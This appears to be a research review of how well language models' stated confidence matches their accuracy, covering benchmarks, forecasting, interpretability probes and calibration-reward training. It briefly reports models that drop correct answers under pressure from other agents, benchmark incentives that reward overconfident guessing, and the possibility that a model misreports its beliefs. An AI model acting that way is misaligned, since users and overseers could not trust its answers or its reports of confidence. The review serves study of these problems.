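In LifeEval, the model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, and guesses the age at which they will die. It then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers didn't need to wait for anyone to die, because US Social Security life tables give the chance q_i that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For a person of age a, a guess k and a margin of r years, the true probability is

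p = Σ S_i q_i, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r,

where S_i = (1 − q_a)(1 − q_{a+1}) … (1 − q_{i−1}) is the chance of surviving from age a to age i.

Questions with known probabilities have two advantages over ordinary questions. The researchers can compare each stated confidence with the known probability, whereas a trivia answer is just right or wrong. They can also measure difficulty as one minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. Predicting age at death to within 20 years is easy for a man who is already 80, and predicting it to within one year is nearly hopeless for a newborn, though the rest of the question is the same.

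With a one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and have found it in people since the 1970s. It can arise without any general bias toward overconfidence if confidence is a noisy signal that responds too little to difficulty.

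The models differed greatly in how much their confidence changed with difficulty. Michael and colleagues fitted a line to overconfidence against difficulty for each model. A slope of 0 means that the gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't change with difficulty, and a slope near 1 means that confidence barely changes. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Its average stated confidence was about 80% for guesses that had a 53% chance of being right. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17 and an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.73 and 0.150 for the six chat models. Almost all the models' guesses had a 53% to 55% chance of being right (48% for Llama 3.1 8B), so differences in accuracy can't explain the differences in calibration.

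Memory could explain part of these results, because the life tables are public and a model that remembers them can work out the right confidence by adding up numbers. An AI grader found strong signs that the model knew the table values in 71% of DeepSeek-R1's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and in half of o3's. But it found almost no such signs in responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, whose ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06 were still better than any chat model's. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only responses with no sign of the tables.

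### Forecasting

Language models cannot have memorised the answers to questions about future events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional human forecasters give probabilities for such events, such as whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Metaculus describes the simplest bots as a language model with a news summary and a prompt that ends by asking for a probability, so their forecasts are the model's stated confidence that the event will happen.

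A team of the ten best bots has nearly caught up with a team of ten professionals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than nine times in ten. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer.

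Metaculus uses proper scoring rules, which heavily penalize extreme overconfidence, so a badly calibrated bot team would struggle to match good human forecasters. Matching them is therefore evidence of reasonable calibration on questions whose answers cannot have leaked. The evidence is indirect because the score also rewards knowledge, so a bot that reads more news can be slightly overconfident and still score well. The comparison is also relative, so two equally overconfident teams could tie.

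A direct test would group the forecasts by probability and count how many in each group came true, which takes many questions. The spring comparison between bots and professionals had 99 questions, 63 of them yes-or-no. If ten of the yes-or-no forecasts were at 70%, anywhere from five to nine could easily come true even with perfect calibration.

It is also unclear how much of the measured calibration comes from the model itself. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities, so some of the calibration comes from the bots' makers. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems of this kind, and that general models are about six months behind.

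Some systems can also achieve calibration by copying a crowd's forecasts. By July 2026, AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a rival test called ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the human forecasts dated from 2024. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that copied the price would have looked well calibrated without estimating anything.

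### The newest models

The evidence for the newest models is mostly indirect and comes from the system cards that developers publish alongside them. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it couldn't look anything up. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the extra answers were right a little less than half the time. Whether answering more often was worse overall depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user, but the results suggest that Mythos 5.1 was no better than Mythos 5 at judging which questions not to answer.

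Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a finding from the new system card that the model is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". In an exercise on research problems, it overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work. This is a failure of judgment on a question with no simple answer key, and it doesn't show whether the model's "90%" answers are right 90% of the time.

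### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and the same model's calibration varied widely between tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of 0.01 on the logic puzzles (97% accuracy), 0.15 on BoolQ (85%) and 0.20 on ConfidenceBench (69%), which fits the hard-easy effect. LifeEval doesn't fit, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses there had only a 54% chance of being right, yet its ECE was 0.03. But the difficulty of a LifeEval question is plain from its wording, since a margin of one year is clearly narrower than a margin of twenty. A trivia question that the model gets slightly wrong looks just like one it gets right. Overconfidence may therefore depend less on how hard a question is than on whether the model can tell that it is hard.

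Model size affects calibration partly because small models get more questions wrong, which makes the same test harder for them. The worst results in each study include those of a small model. The LifeEval results suggest that difficulty doesn't explain all of the variation, since models whose guesses were equally good still differed widely in their confidence. Neither study separates the effects of size, reasoning and better training methods, because the stronger models tend to have all three.

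The two studies also used different prompts. ConfidenceBench's prompt gave models a number to use when guessing. On the multiple-choice sets in the preregistered study, models had to spread 100% over all the options, which might encourage them to leave a few points on answers they have already ruled out, and so look underconfident on easy questions. Neither group tried both prompts on the same questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by D. Yang, Tsai and Yamada in which prompt design substantially changed calibration.

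Finally, the two groups base their verdicts on different measures. "Overconfident" means that a model's average confidence is higher than its average accuracy. ConfidenceBench ranks models by the Brier score, which rewards accuracy and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first even though its confidence was too low on all four kinds of question, and the volunteer, who had the lowest ECE, ranks third.

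## Where the stated number comes from inside the model

A sceptic can accept all of these measurements and still doubt that a model's "90%" describes anything inside the model. People write such phrases constantly, and a model trained on their text could learn when "90%" sounds right without ever assessing its own answer. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that models learn how people express confidence but not how often those people are right, so calibration has to come from outside. (Their company builds the alternative they recommend.)

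However, knowing what a system was trained to do isn't enough to know how it does it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares language models with humans, who track the truth in some domains even though evolution selected them for reproductive success. A model trained to predict text might likewise predict it better by working out whether an answer is right. Researchers can look for such a process in open models, whose internal computations they can read and alter.

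### Following the number through the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a hidden state for every token, which is a vector of several thousand numbers. A mechanism called attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The last token's hidden state at the final layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this one-way flow in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to find out when a model computes its confidence. They studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, mostly on trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally "Confidence:". The model had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had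 an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

The hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating, because the request comes later. If changing that hidden state changes the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer before reaching the request. The researchers tried five kinds of intervention.

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state. The vector here was the average hidden state over 25 answers rated "Almost certain" minus the average over 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference should reflect confidence and not correctness. Adding this vector at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

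Patching tests whether a single hidden state is enough to restore a confidence rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages over other answers, which pushed confident ratings down to the lowest class. They then put back one original hidden state. Restoring the state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none.

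Noising tests whether the model's output depends on a particular hidden state. Replacing the hidden state at the line break with an average over confident and doubtful answers only partly disrupted the confidence ratings.

These results leave open the possibility that the line break only holds a copy of the answer, so the researchers swapped its hidden state between questions. Replacing the hidden state for a confidently rated answer with one from a doubtful answer lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. These shifts were larger than the general disruption from swaps between similarly rated answers. The line break therefore carries some information about confidence that transfers to a different question.

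Finally, they blocked attention between chosen tokens. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. In a version with a very short prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21%, mainly at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. This order suggests that the model gathers information from the answer at the line break and retrieves it at the colon several layers later.

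With the full prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens in between. But when the researchers blocked every later token's link to the last token of the answer, half the ratings changed. When they left only the line break's link in place, 20% changed.

Kumaran and colleagues regard this kind of retrieval as the dominant route, though not the only one. Several different interventions point to the same token, which is strong evidence that the model holds a usable evaluation just after the answer. The evidence that this route dominates is weaker. Restoring the line break recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, although the corrupted answer was still affecting all the other tokens. When the researchers cut every later token off from the line break, four in five ratings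 stayed the same.

Most of these effects also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and in Gemma when it answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, patching and swapping worked, but noising the line break had no effect, apparently because the model's written reasoning also carried information about confidence. Current assistants usually reason before they answer, so their confidence may also come from several places.

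### More than token probability

The number could still be a restatement of the answer's token probabilities, which the model has already computed. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple statistical model that predicts some quantity from a hidden state. They first predicted stated confidence from six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. They then added the hidden state at the line break and measured the improvement:

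R²(unique) = R²(both) − R²(token probabilities)

In the regression, token probabilities explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence (R² = 0.10), and the hidden state at layer 40 explained a further 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, whose hidden state produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence. Gemma's stated confidence therefore mostly reflects something other than token probability.

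The researchers describe the model's evaluation as "a richer evaluation of question-answer fit", but its stated confidence was slightly worse at picking out errors than the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Some of the extra information could concern how familiar a topic is, or how sure people usually sound about it. If the sceptic's claim is that the model invents a number only when asked, that claim is wrong, but the model's evaluation may still draw partly on human habits of sounding sure.

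### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Even if a model evaluates its answers, its stated confidence is often far off. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the model contains better information than its stated confidence reflects. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mostly in their base versions.

They had each model attempt every question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then trained a probe to predict this success rate from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. In a separate prompt, they asked the model how confident it was that it could solve the problem and told it not to solve it. They trained a second probe to predict the number it gave. In Qwen, the accuracy probe reached an R² of 0.55 on new questions, and the confidence probe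 reached 0.85.

Each probe defines a direction in the space of hidden states, along which its prediction rises fastest. The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For the accuracy and confidence probes it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are also nearly perpendicular, so the probes were about as unrelated as chance would make them.

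Perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings, if hidden states tend to vary along both at once. Miao and Ungar checked for this by extracting several directions for each quantity and finding the combinations that correlated best. The correlation peaked at 0.40 and was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers, so the two signals are only weakly related.

They also report that the relationship reverses when one prompt asks for both a rating and a solution. Using directions computed from differences between averages, they found a similarity of up to +0.26 with the confidence-only prompt and as low as −0.63 with the combined one. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so the written reasoning comes too late to affect the rating. Something else about the combined prompt may be responsible, but the experiment doesn't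 identify it.

### A two-stage correction

Miao and Ungar then tried to make the stated number follow the accuracy signal without retraining the model. To find a vector that would move the number, they asked the same questions with notes telling the model to be anything from extremely uncertain to confident, then subtracted the average hidden state of its low-confidence responses from that of its high-confidence ones. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, steering with this vector moved Mistral's average stated confidence from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%, depending on the steering strength.

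The correction starts with the accuracy probe, which reads the hidden state at the end of a question and predicts the model's chance of success. This prediction becomes the target for the model's stated confidence. The procedure then selects the steering strength that produces the target on average. For example, Mistral's average confidence was 51% at a strength of −0.5 and 23% at −0.75, so a target of 30% would need a strength of roughly −0.7. The model states its confidence 50 times under this steering, and the procedure takes the mean. The model solves the problem in a separate, unsteered run, so the steering cannot affect its answer.

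The correction reduced expected calibration error on MATH, the only dataset for which these results are reported, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. An alternative that combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts left calibration errors between 0.195 and 0.463.

The improvement is large, but most of it comes from the probe. A developer could skip the steering and display the probe's prediction next to the answer. The probe also learned from a record of which attempts had succeeded, which the model didn't have. It may have learned which kinds of problem are hard for the model, and a hidden state can contain that information without the model using it. Kumaran and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in Gemma, where they could read confidence from hidden states at tokens on which their interventions had no effect. The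 results therefore show that a better estimate is available from the model's hidden states, but not that the model has made that estimate itself and failed to report it.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Kumaran and colleagues call stated confidence "sophisticated self-evaluation", whereas Miao and Ungar call it largely detached from accuracy. The findings are compatible, partly because one group asked for confidence in an answer already written and the other asked for a prediction before any answer existed. Predicting whether you can solve an integral is a different task from checking your finished solution. A rating can also come from a real internal evaluation that isn't very good, as Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 suggests.

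The two steering vectors may also represent different things. Kumaran's group compared answers that the model had rated differently under the same instructions. Miao and Ungar compared how the model responded to notes about how confident to be, so their vector may partly represent how sure the model has been told to sound. Kumaran's group leaves open whether such notes change the model's evaluation after the answer or only its final choice of words. They trained probes for both correctness and confidence at the line break, but did not report the angle between them. Measuring that angle would test whether the model's evaluation of a finished answer is as unrelated to accuracy as its advance predictions are.

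### Conditions for a belief

Suppose the hidden state after an answer really does drive the stated number. Is it a belief that the answer is right? Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what researchers read from the representation is mostly right, on questions where the model should know the answer.
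- Coherence: the readings fit together. A claim and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1, and a paraphrase should not change the reading.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in a way appropriate to belief, when it produces its output.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe reads a model's beliefs because, on settled facts, "true" coincides with properties such as "accepted by the scientific community". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of some probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. Uniformity matters especially for contested claims because researchers can only train a probe on claims with known answers. The probe can reveal what a model believes about an unsettled claim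 only if the same reading method also works there.

Probes could predict from Gemma's hidden state after an answer whether the answer was right, so that state carries some information about accuracy. The interventions give evidence of only one use of that state, giving a rating. Miao and Ungar found that a steering vector built only from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on other subjects. In Llama, it moved average stated confidence on a broad knowledge test between 4% and 76%, but in Qwen only between 58% and 69%. This is evidence about the direction that drives the stated number, but they did not report whether their accuracy probe works on subjects it wasn't trained on.

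### Acting on a stated probability

Beliefs normally guide actions as well as reports. Someone who gives a 90% chance of rain but leaves the umbrella at home either doesn't mind getting wet or doesn't believe the 90%. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences among outcomes. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

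If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, it should contain everything the model's decision reveals about the patient:

P(ill | stated probability, action) = P(ill | stated probability)

If, among patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of heart disease, the ones it diagnoses are ill more often than the ones it clears, its decisions reflect information that the 30% left out. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should also shift toward actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

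Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information test. To see how much the failures mattered, they predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability, with and without the model's action. Including the action reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. Choices rose strictly with stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly moved the wrong way in one.

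For the stronger models, the stated probability is a fair but incomplete summary of what drives their decisions. Noise may explain some of what it leaves out. If a model rounds its probabilities or gives slightly different ones each time, its action provides a second noisy measurement of the same belief, so the two together are more informative than the stated probability alone. Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model believes its number, because a model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also pass.

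These tests concern use. The same study included a test of coherence, based on a rule that any set of probabilities must satisfy:

P(ill) = Σ P(ill | group j) × P(group j)

The groups might be age bands, for example, if the prompt doesn't give the patient's age. The models' stated probabilities deviated from this rule by considerably more than those of a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one, so stated probabilities can guide decisions reasonably well even when they are inconsistent with one another.

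### Answers that change under pressure

A belief should also survive some contradiction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then asked the questions again after showing the model a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after the other agents named him.

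This was a pilot experiment with one model, and the effect was smaller in the main study. There, Xu and colleagues also asked about facts related to each answer, such as details of Viana's career, and calculated a score:

S = p(target) × [p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ]^(1/m)

Here p(target) is how often the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same figure for each of m related questions. When the other agents were unanimously wrong, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 97% to 62% on low-scoring facts and from 98% to 81% on high-scoring ones. The model did markedly better if just one agent gave the right answer. The score is close to what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by coherence. The smaller drop for high-scoring facts suggests that an answer is more stable when the model also knows related facts. But high-scoring facts also tended to be easier and better known, which could account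 for some of their stability.

Changing an answer under these conditions isn't always a mistake. Suppose someone is 99% sure of an answer, and then six independent witnesses all give a different one. If each witness is three times as likely to give that answer when it is true as when the original is true, the odds in favour of the original fall from 99:1 to 99:729, a probability of about 12%. We can't tell from the model's answer alone whether it made a reasonable update or simply went along with the group. It would help to know whether the model treats the new answer as true when answering a related question.

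Models can also abandon true claims when nobody has contradicted them. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, asked 16 open models to judge simple statements, such as that the city of Surat is in India. They then repeated the questions after a list of 100 statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. In the worst case, a model stopped accepting 36.3% of the true statements it had accepted before. Statements from well-known fiction had much less effect. The paper reports a similar figure for probes, up to 32.7%, but this came from retraining the probe with the invented statements labelled as true. The model hadn't changed, so that figure reflects how much a probe's reading depends on its training labels.

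Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave stability over time out of their four conditions, so a representation could meet all four and still shift during a conversation. The working definition of belief as whatever explains a model's answers across contexts is stricter on this point and would exclude an answer that flips whenever other agents disagree. Xu's group selected facts by answer agreement and never asked the model for its confidence, so its stated confidence in such cases is unknown. It might have fallen along with accuracy or stayed just as high for the wrong answer.

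## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Probes of a model's hidden states can often predict its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. Training could close that gap, but the usual kinds of training tend to widen it.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Most benchmarks for language models use this marking scheme. If two models know the same facts, one that always guesses will score higher on average than one that admits when it is unsure.

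Some errors are hard to avoid in a base model, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" in those cases, but not if developers optimize for right-or-wrong scores. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, since they doubt that a few extra tests for made-up facts would outweigh all the others.

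Reinforcement learning creates the same incentive. A model attempts many problems, software checks the answers, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model got 63% right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures it would get if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

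Preference training may add to the problem. If raters favour an assured answer over a hedged one with the same content, training makes assured wording more likely whether or not the answer is right. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites several studies in which post-training, including learning from human feedback, affected stated confidence even when task performance improved. But the effect may not be all bad, since Tian's group found in 2023 that post-trained assistants' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities.

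Small post-trained models can be extremely overconfident. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models on 524 trivia questions and asked for a percentage confidence after each answer. Most of the models got between 59% and 76% right, but on average they stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their answers. Two models never went below 50%. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by stated confidence ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and nearly all of that separation came from the few answers with lower confidence. Cacioli used one short prompt and always took the model's most probable output, so a fuller prompt might have produced more varied ratings. The base model he tried gave no confidence ratings, so the study can't show which stage of training causes the overconfidence.

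### A reward for calibration

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), includes the stated confidence in the reward. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second subtracts the squared error that the Brier score averages. At full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. A wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0.

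If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

E[R] = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected score is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is correct. If p = 0.6, stating 60% gives an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for claiming certainty and 0.27 for stating 30%.

The maximum expected reward, p², rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. Swapping an answer with a 60% chance of being correct for one with a 30% chance would lower that maximum from 0.36 to 0.09. In theory, then, calibration does not reduce accuracy. Squared error alone would not give the model this incentive. The model could get a perfect calibration score by giving an obviously wrong answer to every question with 0% confidence, whereas a calibrated 60% answer would lose 0.24 on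 average. Damani and colleagues point out this risk in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration.

The size of the penalty also needs a limit. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule too, and using it in place of the squared error gives

R = y + y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)

With the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with p = 0.6 scores −0.07 on average, so a model does better by giving the wrong answer "turnip" at 0% confidence, which still scores 0. A larger bonus for right answers only moves the problem to lower probabilities, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence q approaches 0. At 0.1% confidence, the penalty is 6.9 points. The squared error never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 for a right answer is always enough to offset it.

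### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions with supporting paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions. For comparison, they trained a second model only to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

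| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

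On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) and lowered accuracy by about one point. Some of the improvement in calibration carried over to the other datasets, but their ECE of 0.21 is still poor. Training on mathematics produced the same pattern, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. After that training, the second model detected errors in mathematics better than RLCR did (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.67), but not errors in other subjects.

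The written analysis of uncertainty helped a little. Without it, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. But when the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward wrote the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence was consistent across different answers to the same question. They sampled several responses and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. For example, if a model answers 1869 with 70% confidence in one conversation and 1859 with 60% in another, the total is 130%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 100%. On unfamiliar questions they often exceeded 100%, though by less than with the right-or-wrong reward, so the model could still express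 high confidence in contradictory answers. The reward scores each response without comparing it to the others.

### Confidence targets in the prompt

A user may not care about the model's exact confidence, as long as it answers only when it is sure enough. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained models to follow a confidence target t in the prompt, such as 0.9, and to abstain if they can't meet it. The basic reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so at a target of 0.9, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is above t.

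This is closely related to RLCR. Multiply the rewards by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. A model that answers whenever the target is below q then earns, averaged over all targets from 0 to 1 and doubled,

2 ∫₀^q (y − t) dt = 2qy − q² = y − (q − y)²

which is the RLCR reward. Stating a confidence of q amounts to answering for every user whose target is below q.

In an earlier attempt at this training by Wu et al., models abstained equally often regardless of the target. He et al. attribute this to GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses are wrong and half abstain, the wrong ones receive −1 at a target of 0.5 and −9 at a target of 0.9, but both become −1 after the subtraction and division, so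 the size of the penalty has no effect. He et al. removed the division. To keep the largest penalties from destabilizing training, they also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets, without changing how confident a model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their version of Qwen3-4B went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%. They also compared their method with RLCR on a larger model, Qwen3-30B, discarding RLCR answers whose stated confidence was below the target. Averaged equally over eight benchmarks, accuracy fell short of the target by 8.3 points with their method and 9.2 with RLCR. Their method also allows finer control, because the RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of ten points.

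The worst results were on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. The 30B model got 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. When given higher targets, it abstained on many of these questions, but the published averages imply that only about 9% of its remaining answers were right, so it had hardly learned which questions to answer.

### Confidence in the reasoning

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state a second confidence, r, in its reasoning. It subtracts an extra penalty from the RLCR reward: λ₁(q − r)² if the answer is right and λ₂r² if it is wrong, where λ₁ and λ₂ are adjustable weights. This is meant to discourage high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning.

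After training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.17 on other subjects, compared with 0.22 under RLCR, and was slightly more accurate. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE on other subjects fell from 0.20 to 0.16, but the AUROC stayed at 0.54. The method lowered that model's confidence to a more suitable level without making the model better at finding errors.

With the extra penalty, the model also no longer maximizes its reward by stating its true confidence in the answer. If both weights are 1, the best value of q is p/(1 + p(1 − p)), so a model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 48%. Wherever the model is overconfident, lowering its stated confidence will look like better calibration. This is a reason to doubt that the second number works mainly by making the model assess its reasoning. It can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the penalty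 on wrong answers alone, which leaves the best q at p, cut the ECE to 0.15.

### Several answers with probabilities

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to train models to list several answers, each with its own confidence, much as a doctor with an incomplete history would list several possible diagnoses. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. In one example, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

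On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, a model trained to list three diagnoses found an average of 0.77 acceptable ones per case. Three attempts by an ordinary RLCR model found 0.65 and used nearly three times as much text. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single attempt by the ordinary model. On programming problems, though, the first answer improved as well, from 27% to 48%.

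Calibration depended on the task. On the medical cases, confidence in the first answer was about as well calibrated as with ordinary RLCR. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. It should usually have left most of the probability unassigned, but it did not learn to do so in training, even though the reward favours it.

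### Confidence levels that models rarely try

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model outputs. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three recent open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. When the models were wrong, they still mostly stated the same few high values.

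The mathematics of training makes this hard to change. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states confidence level i, uᵢ the expected reward for doing so, and J the model's average reward. The model computes a score ηᵢ for each level and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope that training follows is

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

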